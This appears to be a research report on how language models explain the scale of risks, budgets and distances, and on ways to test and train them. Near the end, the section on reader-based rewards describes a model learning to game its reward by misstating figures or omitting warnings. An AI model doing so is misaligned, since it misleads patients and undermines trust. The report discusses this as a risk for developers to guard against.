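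The zeros probably reflect the prompt more than the models' ability. Ahamed and colleagues asked for a short, easy text and didn't mention figures. When they added a little wording to the prompt, nearly all the figures returned. But ordinary users write short prompts too, so an assistant's default matters. The researchers ran each prompt only once per procedure with each model, and didn't test whether patients understood the summaries with figures better.

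Their scoring rule would also fail for rare events, because it accepted any figure within one or two percentage points of the paper's. For the allergic reaction, an answer of "1%" would pass despite being 2,500 times too high.

### Doubts that disappear too

*Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models* (Cherla, Naci and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models' answers include what is uncertain about a treatment. It covered the ten recently approved cancer drugs on which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, spends the most. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recorded 38 doubts about the evidence for these drugs. Some trials, for example, had no comparison group because every patient received the drug.

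When Cherla and colleagues asked how well each drug worked, the four models mentioned between 2 and 4 of the 38 doubts. When asked directly whether anything was uncertain, they still mentioned only between 5 and 8, and most models gave similar, vague caveats for every drug. The first result is partly excusable because a short answer can't list every concern, but the second is harder to defend, since users learn nothing about a particular drug from a caveat that fits any drug. All four models, which included ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and an assistant that searches the web could find the FDA's reviews.

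A claim can also omit the size of an effect. "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" is true whether the risk falls from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.3%. Linguists call such unquantified generalisations generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 192 lay people, 240 people with postgraduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research findings on five-point scales. Both models rated the findings as applying more broadly than lay people did, and ChatGPT-5 rated their credibility about one point higher. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more cautious than lay people.

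The researchers also asked people and models to choose the best way to report a result. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, but only 6% of people did, and 64% of people preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek's choices were closer to people's. The study collected ratings and preferences, not explanations written by models, but its results fit earlier research, cited by Peters and colleagues, in which models often turned qualified claims into generics when they summarised science.

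### What readers take away

Patients may learn about as much from a model's summary as from a professional one. In a randomised trial in Croatia, 133 patients with breast cancer read summaries of two Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a medical question. One review covered exercise and the other psychological support. Patients read either the original plain-language summaries or versions by ChatGPT-4o. The trial found no overall difference in comprehension, trust, clarity or intention to follow the advice. But a comprehension score for a whole summary can't show whether readers understood the size of any one benefit, and neither topic depends on a tiny probability.

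Trials of "chatbots" don't always test language models. AYA-RISE is a chatbot and web portal that explains inherited cancer risk to people aged 12 to 24. Its trial began in 2021, and the registration, as reproduced in Tundra Space's *AYA-RISE*, describes the chatbot's text as "created by real people". The chatbot therefore almost certainly picks from prepared messages, so the trial's results would be weak evidence about assistants that compose their own.

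No published study appears to have measured what lay readers believe after an assistant explains a trillion dollars or a one-in-a-million chance. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 only down to a 5% chance, and they leave open whether lay people would interpret the model's words as intended.

### Can models do the sums?

Researchers have tested models' arithmetic far more often than their explanations. Ni's review, *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that leading models routinely make mistakes when they compare numbers, add large ones or use scientific notation. That is probably too pessimistic for today's strongest assistants, which can run code. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, by asking them to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most models made some errors at 20 digits, but a version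 of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did not show the same decline in accuracy. $2 trillion has only 13 digits when written out, and explaining it seldom takes more than a division.

Units may cause more trouble than long numbers. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested small and open models on the same quantities in different notations and units. Mistral Small 4 got only 70% of the unit questions right. Its wrong answers were off by exact powers of ten, as if it had calculated in centimetres and labelled the result in metres, and nothing in such an answer would warn the reader.

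Unfamiliar currencies are another weak point, at least for older models. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that seven open models answering questions about fiscal data averaged 63% accuracy in US dollars, 53% in euros and about 1% in Uzbek soms.

### Choosing the questions

A test of how well assistants explain scale should cover the range users ask about. It could include one probability near each power of ten from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and sums from $1 million to $10 trillion. The figures should fall between powers of ten, such as 1 in 250,000, because readers who notice that every answer is a power of ten will start guessing.

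Some questions should also contain a trap:

| Trap | Example | Mistake it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An odd period | A deficit for eleven months | Comparing it with a full year |
| An unclear denominator | A risk per tablet | Treating it as a risk per patient |
| A foreign currency | A budget of 1 trillion yen | Treating yen as dollars |
| Close values in different units | 110 cm and 1.2 m | Comparing 110 with 1.2 |
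| No known figure | A side effect listed as "not known" | Inventing a rate |
| An error in the source | An article with a wrong conversion | Copying the error |

*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* found that models made more mistakes when two quantities were nearly equal, which is a reason to include close values. The last trap adapts an experiment from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), which planted unit-conversion errors in models' reasoning. Accuracy fell by about 9% on average. GPT-4o mini continued reasoning from a wrong value in one example, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

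### Checking the text before anyone reads it

A program can find many faults in an explanation without a human reader. It can extract every figure, redo the arithmetic, and compare the unit, the period and the denominator with those in the source. It should also open any source the assistant names and confirm that the figure is there. A 5% tolerance is enough to allow for rounding to two significant figures.

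The scoring also needs to be checked. When *Same Quantity, Different Answer* tested scientific notation, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at first scored 2%. It scored 99% after the researchers allowed for the way it had written its answers. Answer keys can also be wrong. *PyraMathBench* (2026), a collection of maths tests, includes 3,444 questions on converting numbers between formats. Its description gives 113 as the correct reading of both "1.13e+2" and "one hundred and three". That may be only a slip in the paper, but the same mistake in an answer key would cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

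Tests should also score an answer's exactness separately from how well it conveys scale. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, includes a question about what $50,000 becomes after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The answer is $53,892.27. The free version of ChatGPT 5 gave $53,908.65 and scored zero. The $16 difference matters on a bank statement, but the error is only 0.03% and would not change anyone's sense of how large the sum is.

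### The round trip

An explanation can pass all these checks and still leave the reader with the wrong idea. A round-trip test looks for this by sending a quantity through an explanation and back:

1. The assistant receives a question and writes its explanation.
2. A lay reader who has seen neither the question nor the source reads only the explanation.
3. The reader estimates the original quantity, for example by saying how many of 10 million people who take the drug would have a reaction.
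4. The researcher compares the estimate with the truth.

Petridis and colleagues ran a round-trip test in which each model read back its own words, which measures self-consistency. The test would measure communication if a person read the model's words instead.

As in the first section, the error in orders of magnitude is

|log₁₀(estimate ÷ truth)|.

Suppose the true probability is 1 in 250,000 and the median reader says 1 in 20,000. The estimate is 250,000 ÷ 20,000 = 12.5 times the true value, and log₁₀ 12.5 is about 1.1, so the error is about 1.1 orders of magnitude. In percentage points, the same error is only 0.0046, which looks negligible.

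A score of 1.1 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Petridis and colleagues' baseline was a model that always answers 50. The equivalent here is a reader who ignores every explanation and always answers 1 in 10,000. For seven questions, one at each power of ten from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, this reader's errors would be 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.7. An average error of 1.1 would therefore be only a little better than ignoring the explanations.

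The test should also include a group that sees only the bare figure. If those readers do just as well, the explanation didn't help. If individual errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, 100 readers per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 2.5), but not a much smaller one.

The measure is undefined for a reader who answers zero, and many people will treat a 4-in-a-million chance as zero, so researchers should report the share of such answers separately. It also doesn't distinguish exaggerating a risk from understating it, though the two can do different harm. The median answer can also look accurate when every reader is wrong. If half the readers say 1 in 2,500 and half say 1 in 25 million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is the correct answer, 1 in 250,000, yet each reader is off by a factor of 100. Researchers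 should therefore calculate each person's error first and then take the median of the errors, which here is 2 orders of magnitude.

### When the reader only repeats the figure

If an explanation includes the words "1 in 250,000", a reader can copy them into the answer box and get a perfect score, with zero error. That shows the reader can recall the figure, but they may have no sense of how small the chance is.

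Asking users to state the risk out of 10 million makes it harder to copy the figure they were given, but it also partly tests their arithmetic. A better question requires a sense of size and very little calculation: "If all 50,000 people in a town took this drug, would you expect anyone to have a severe reaction?" At a risk of 1 in 250,000, the expected number of reactions is 0.2 and the chance of at least one is about 18%, so "probably not" is right. Someone who answers "dozens" has not understood the risk, even if they remember the figure.

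Researchers can also hide the original figure and ask readers to estimate it from the rest of the explanation, much as the experiments on news perspectives had readers estimate numbers they had not seen. This tests whether a comparison conveys size by itself, but it is less fair to good explanations that give a proportion instead of a total. Someone who reads that the government spent $142 for every $100 it took in has learned something useful about the deficit, but cannot work out that it was $2 trillion. The right question for that explanation is what share of spending the revenue did not cover (about 30%).

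The test should also record how confident readers are, because a longer explanation could make them more confident without making them more accurate. Petridis and colleagues cite research in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

### Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million

Average error can also miss cases where people respond to very different chances in the same way, as they did in Kunreuther's chemical plant research. To test for this, researchers could show one group a model's explanation of a 1 in 10,000 risk and another group the same model's explanation of a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. Each person should see only one explanation, as most users do, because seeing both would make the difference obvious.

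The true chances are two orders of magnitude apart. Sensitivity is the gap between the two groups' estimates divided by this true gap. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means readers can't tell the risks apart. The table shows invented results for two assistants.

| | Estimate when the truth is 1 in 10,000 | Estimate when the truth is 1 in 1,000,000 | Average error | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
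| Assistant A | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Assistant B | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Both assistants have the same average error. Assistant A's readers exaggerate every risk tenfold but could still choose sensibly between two drugs. Assistant B's readers are nearly right about the larger risk and far too worried about the smaller one.

Researchers should ask both groups to mark on a slider how large the risk seems, and to say whether they would take the drug. No position on the slider is correct, but if both groups choose the same one, the explanations have failed to convey a hundredfold difference in risk.

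### Asking the same thing in other words

The test should ask about the same risk in different ways, as users might: "Is 1 in 250,000 a lot?", "Should I be scared of this drug?" or "That's basically never, isn't it?" The answers should leave readers with about the same estimate. The test should also change the notation, since some users will write 0.0004% or 4 in a million.

A model's answers to the same prompt can vary from one run to the next, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues wrote ten versions of their instructions and ran each prompt ten times. A test of explanations could do the same, then randomly assign the answers to new readers who don't know whether the user sounded calm or frightened. If readers' median estimate of the risk is 1 in 200,000 after the answers to the calm question and 1 in 20,000 after the answers to the frightened one, the risk conveyed has shifted tenfold. Because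 the assignment is random, the readers' own fear can't explain the shift.

A sympathetic opening is a fault only if it changes the estimate. The assistant should answer differently, though, when one version of the question adds relevant information, such as an earlier allergic reaction. The test set needs a few such questions to catch a model that gives everyone the same reply.

### What model judges can replace

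Having people grade answers is slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model instead. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations. Doctors wrote rubrics for them that list what earns or loses an answer points, and a model uses these rubrics to grade each answer.

A rubric for scale could award points for giving the absolute risk, keeping the time period it covers and warning about symptoms. A model can check thousands of answers against such a rubric overnight, and this check would have caught the missing percentages in ChatGPT's chemotherapy summary. The criteria have to be specific, because the vague caveats that Cherla and colleagues found would satisfy "mentions uncertainty" but not "says that the trial had no comparison group". The false claim that 50 square kilometres is four times the size of Golden Gate Park would also earn a point for "includes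 a familiar comparison".

A model judge is a poor substitute for a lay reader in a round trip. Much of the error in "two Californias" comes from people misjudging California's size, and a model that has the correct area won't reproduce that mistake. Telling the model to answer as a lay person may not help enough. Peters and colleagues found that models' ratings differed from lay people's in the opposite direction from scientists' ratings, so a model's interpretation of a sentence may not match the public's.

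Good answers also don't guarantee that users make good decisions. Ahamed and colleagues cite a randomised study in which people who used language models for medical decisions did no better than people who used Google.

Developers could still use a model to predict readers' errors. They would collect readers' estimates for a few hundred explanations, check how closely the model predicts the errors on explanations it hasn't seen, and use it to discard the worst drafts. They would need new estimates from readers whenever the assistant's style changed, and especially if they used the model's scores to train the assistant.

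### Reporting results by numeracy

Averaging results over all readers can make the wrong explanation look better. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, explanation A works very well for numerate readers but badly for everyone else, while B works reasonably well for both groups.

| Average error | More numerate readers | Less numerate readers | Sample with 20% less numerate | Sample with 34% less numerate |
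| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation A | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

A wins in the first sample and B in the second, although the explanations are the same. The 34% is the share of American adults at Level 1 or below in the OECD survey. Research samples can easily have a smaller share. Most of the "lay people" in the study by Peters and colleagues had a university degree.

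Researchers should give readers a short numeracy test, set quotas so that enough people with low scores take part, and publish the error and the sensitivity for each group. They should also report how many people they excluded and why. Peters and colleagues dropped 38 of 499 respondents for failing an attention check. This is normal practice, but in a study of how well people understand numbers, a rule that drops "careless" answers could remove the readers who found the explanation hardest, so an attention check should not depend on arithmetic.

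## How could models be trained to explain scale faithfully?

Testing explanations on readers can show that an assistant exaggerates small risks. To correct this, developers first need a clear idea of how the model should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document describing the behavior they want and train their models to follow it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

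OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the Model Spec in October 2026. One of the Spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says that a model unsure of a quantity should use round numbers and words such as "about", and give a range where appropriate. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "100-150" and rejects "127". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most style rules, so this rule may have changed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared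 the two texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Some of the honesty principles in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) apply to numbers and scale, though the honesty section doesn't mention either. Claude should be "calibrated", which includes not sounding more or less confident than it is. It should also never try to create false impressions, even through "technically true statements", "deceptive framing" or "selective emphasis". That would rule out frightening a user by saying that a pill "doubles the risk" of blood clots while hiding how rare clots are.

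Both companies define honesty mainly by what the model knows and intends. An assistant that writes "1 in 250,000" in good faith meets that standard even if the reader overestimates the risk as a result. A developer could add a more specific rule: "Choose the wording that gives the reader the most accurate sense of how large the number is, and never change the number to do so."

The table lists five ways to get a model to follow such a rule, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them gives lay readers a better sense of very large or very small numbers.

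| Method | What it might improve | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | Missing figures, totals and periods | Medical summaries, scored on the facts they included |
| Calculators and search | Wrong arithmetic and outdated figures | Tests of arithmetic and word choice |
| Examples by risk communicators | Format, rounding and choice of comparison | Training models to hedge their answers |
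| Preference training | Whatever raters notice and like | User feedback on caveats and tone |
| Rewards based on readers' beliefs | The reader's sense of size | Training on trivia questions |

### Instructions and tools

Developers can put instructions in the hidden text that a model receives before each conversation. For scale, they might write: "Give risks as counts out of the same total. Name the group and the period. Round to two significant figures." Concrete requests like these can work well. In the study of medical summaries, a slightly longer prompt restored nearly all the missing facts.

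General requests seem to work less well. *MetaFaith* (2025) measured how closely the confidence models express matches their actual confidence in their answers. Without instructions on uncertainty, every model scored around 0.5 or lower, no better than if it had expressed confidence at random. Asking models to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, and no single wording worked best for all of them. Even with the best prompts, models often gave low-confidence answers without hedging.

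A calculator can do the divisions and conversions, and a search can find the current rate and its source. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the exact statistics and found that correct figures don't guarantee good wording. The models' scores did vary less across topics such as floods and restaurants, so tools may make explanations more consistent without making them clearer.

Search can also introduce false precision. In one example that OpenAI approved in 2025, the assistant looks up Paraguay's population and answers "approximately 6,972,807". "About 7 million" is within 0.4% of that figure and much easier to remember. A developer could have the search tool return a rounded figure with its unit, period and denominator, so the model doesn't have to work them out from a web page.

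### Examples written by experts

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Risk communicators could write good answers to questions about side effects, deficits and distances, and the model would learn to imitate those answers.

Training examples need to include hard cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. For scale, a hard case might be a drug with both common and rare side effects. Each risk is easier to picture as a number out of a small group of people, but the risks are easier to compare when they're all given out of the same number of people. Pairs of examples would also help. In one pair, a calm user and a frightened user could ask about the same risk and get the same figure. In another, the user could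 ask the same question about a risk of 1 in 10,000 and a risk of 1 in a million, and the answers should make the difference clear.

Experts can be wrong about what readers will understand, so developers should try the examples on lay readers before training a model on them.

A model may give different answers when someone repeats a question, yet state each one without hedging. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) address this common problem with a fine-tuning method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They collect a model's own answers, add hedges that reflect how much the answers vary, and train the model on the result.

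Suppose a model gives the rate of a drug reaction as 4 in a million in seven replies out of ten, and as 40 in a million in the other three. After training, it should still give each answer about as often as before, but word the answers as "probably 4 in a million" and "possibly 40 in a million, but I'm not sure". Eikema and colleagues tested this kind of training on factual questions with several models and report that it also works when the model expresses its uncertainty as a number.

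Under this method, wording is faithful if it matches the model's own uncertainty, even if the reader ends up with an inaccurate belief. If a model gives the same wrong rate every time, the method adds no hedge. It also doesn't help readers understand how small 4 in a million is. Looking up a published side-effect rate would remove most of the doubt that a hedge would express.

### What raters reward

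In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use the choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r* such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Developers then train the assistant to write answers that score highly. Accuracy raises the score only if raters notice it. Suppose one answer is plain and correct, while another has a vivid comparison with the wrong multiplier. If raters spot the mistake 20% of the time and choose the plain answer, but prefer the vivid answer in 70% of the remaining cases, the vivid answer wins 56% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. These percentages are invented, but such mistakes are easy to miss. For example, the wrong figure for Golden Gate Park appeared in a research paper.

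Little direct evidence shows which explanations of scale raters prefer. The closest comes from Hullman and colleagues, who found that readers liked multiples of familiar objects, even though these had barely improved estimates in a separate task. Raters may also prefer confident figures, since vague caveats lower people's trust in a number.

Developers adjust their models to suit users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. OpenAI doesn't say whether it used preference training for this. Some caveats are worth cutting, such as those that would apply to any cancer drug. But users who find caveats tiresome may also dislike a useful one, such as a warning that a side-effect rate is based on a single case.

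The update also suggests that some users dislike answers that sound too sure. Most people in the 2026 study by Peters and colleagues likewise preferred "this study suggests" to a bare claim. So preference training can make a model overconfident, but it doesn't have to. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) cite a 2023 OpenAI finding that models trained on human feedback tend to be badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. They say a simple adjustment fixes this.

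A developer could have each rater read one answer and estimate the quantity it describes, then ask other raters to choose their favourite from the answers that led to accurate estimates. Training would still reflect people's preferences about tone and length, while giving less of an advantage to answers that are vivid but misleading.

### Rewarding what a reader comes to believe

A developer could also drop preferences and reward the model for the accuracy of the reader's belief. Band and colleagues did this for a related problem. They wanted a model's long answers to show how likely its claims were to be true. The training repeats four steps:

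1. The model receives a broad request *q*, such as to write a paragraph about a topic, and writes a text *z*.
2. A reader sees the text and a specific question *x* on the same topic.
3. The reader gives a probability for each possible answer. The probability given to the correct answer, *y*, is *f*(*x*, *z*)*ᵧ*.
4. The model receives the reward log *f*(*x*, *z*)*ᵧ*.

The logarithm is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one the model favours is correct 60% of the time. If the text leads the reader to a 60% forecast, the average reward (using natural logarithms) is 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4, or about −0.67. If the text sounds so sure that the reader's forecast is 99%, the average falls to about −1.85, because the reward is very low when the reader is confident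 and wrong.

Band and colleagues used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. It first needed examples of how to express doubt, so they sampled many answers to each request and had a stronger model summarise them in one paragraph. The summary's confidence in each claim reflected how often that claim had appeared in the answers. They fine-tuned Llama on these summaries, then began training it with the reward.

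Human readers would have been too slow and costly for the second stage, so another model took their place. It extracted the possible answers from the text and gave each one a probability. The full reward was

log *f*(*x*, *z*)*ᵧ* − λ |1 − Σ *f*(*x*, *z*)| − β log(π(*z* | *q*) / π₀(*z* | *q*)).

The second term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. In the third, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the model from the first stage, so the penalty grows as the model drifts from its earlier way of writing. This makes it harder for the model to exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

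People who read the trained model's texts made better-calibrated forecasts on trivia questions than people who read texts from a model trained only to be factual, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. In tests with simulated readers, the benefit extended to science and biomedical questions and to short biographies. In one biography, the model stated 75% confidence in one claim about a racing-car designer and 90% in another, a range far from chances of one in a million.

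Band's model was also trained on a different task, conveying its confidence in an answer rather than the size of a known quantity. To adapt the method to the allergic reaction, a developer could ask the reader, "How likely is a person who takes this drug to have a severe reaction?" The best text would lead the reader to answer 4 in a million.

### Scoring tiny probabilities

Squared error, which many developers would think of first, is also a strictly proper scoring rule. If *p̂* is the reader's forecast, and *y* is 1 when the reaction happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (*p̂* − *y*)². Suppose one reader forecasts 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 1,000,000. If the reaction happens, their penalties are 0.9998 and 0.999998. If it doesn't, both are almost zero. The scores are nearly identical either way, even though the forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred.

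If the reaction happens, the logarithmic penalty is −ln *p̂*, which is 9.2 for the first reader and 13.8 for the second. At a true rate of 1 in a million, this clear difference would appear only about once in a million cases. In the other cases, the penalties are 0.0001 and 0.000001.

When a reliable rate *p* is available, a developer doesn't have to wait for reactions and can calculate the average penalty directly. The extra penalty for believing *p̂* instead of *p* is (*p̂* − *p*)² with squared error, and

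*p* ln(*p*/*p̂*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p̂*))

with the logarithmic score. The table gives both in millionths, next to the error in orders of magnitude.

| True chance | Reader's belief | Squared error | Logarithmic score | Orders of magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 10,000 | 20,400 | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0098 | 94 | 2 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 0.000001 | 3.6 | 2 |
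| 1 in a million | Zero | 0.000001 | Infinite | Undefined |

Squared error penalizes mistaking 1 in a million for 1 in 10,000 about a million times less than mistaking 50% for 60%. A model trained on both kinds of question would have almost no incentive to explain the rare risk well. The logarithmic score reduces that ratio to about 200.

However, when the true chance is 1 in a million, the logarithmic score penalizes exaggerating it a hundredfold about 26 times as much as understating it a hundredfold. Training with this score could therefore teach a model to play down tiny risks, as long as no reader concluded that the chance was zero. Band and colleagues trained with the logarithmic score but did not use it to evaluate their models, because readers sometimes gave the correct answer a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite.

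The error in orders of magnitude penalises a hundredfold overestimate and a hundredfold underestimate equally, whether the chance is large or small. It can also score beliefs about dollars or distances. Developers would have to replace answers of "zero" with a small value, such as 1 in a billion. When the evidence is uncertain, the measure can also favour a belief that understates the risk. Suppose the true rate of reactions to a drug is equally likely to be 1 or 16 in a million. A belief of 4 in a million has the smallest average squared error in orders of magnitude, but the patient's overall chance of a reaction is the ordinary average, 8.5 in a million. The logarithmic score would favour 8.5. The error in orders of magnitude is probably the better choice for well-measured quantities, and the logarithmic score for risks with wide ranges.

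### How reader-based rewards can go wrong

A simulated reader may be much more numerate than the public. Band and colleagues justified using one by arguing that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task", and they told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. That was reasonable for trivia, but people struggle with scale largely because of how they read numbers and what they already believe, for example about the size of California.

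The simulated reader may also just copy the figure, as people can in a round-trip test. Training would then not reward the model for adding a useful comparison or removing a confusing one. Hiding the figure from the reader would help, but the model might learn to state it in another form, such as "four millionths".

Training the simulated reader to predict real people's errors would make it more realistic. The developer could then base the reward on the numeracy group with the larger error, so that the model couldn't score well by serving only numerate users.

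But with a realistic reader, the model may also learn to lie. Suppose people who read "4 in a million" tend to believe 40 in a million. A model could correct their belief by writing "0.4 in a million", and would earn a higher reward than if it gave the true figure. It might also lower readers' estimates by leaving out the symptoms that need emergency help. Developers should first check the figures and essential warnings, and give no reward to an answer that fails.

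A model trained on medical examples may learn habits that don't suit other subjects. "4 in a million people" works for a side effect because the total is a group of patients. Applied to money, the same habit might lead the model to divide every sum by the population, even the price of a private company's purchase. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 40 trillion kilometres away, and comparing that distance to a number of people doesn't make it easier to grasp. Travel time might help more, since a spacecraft moving at 17 kilometres a second would take about 75,000 years to get there.

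Band's results on biographies are encouraging because the model had trained only on trivia-style questions. But biographies also consist of factual claims that are true or false, so expressing confidence in them is much the same task. Moving from explaining side effects to explaining deficits is a bigger change, because the unit, the denominator and the kind of comparison that helps are all different.

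Developers can check for this problem by leaving whole subjects out of training, for example by training a model on medicine and budgets and testing it on astronomy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that measures how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. A similar set for scale would need estimates from human readers in every subject, because a model could follow a rule about round numbers perfectly and still leave people with the wrong idea of how far away a star is.
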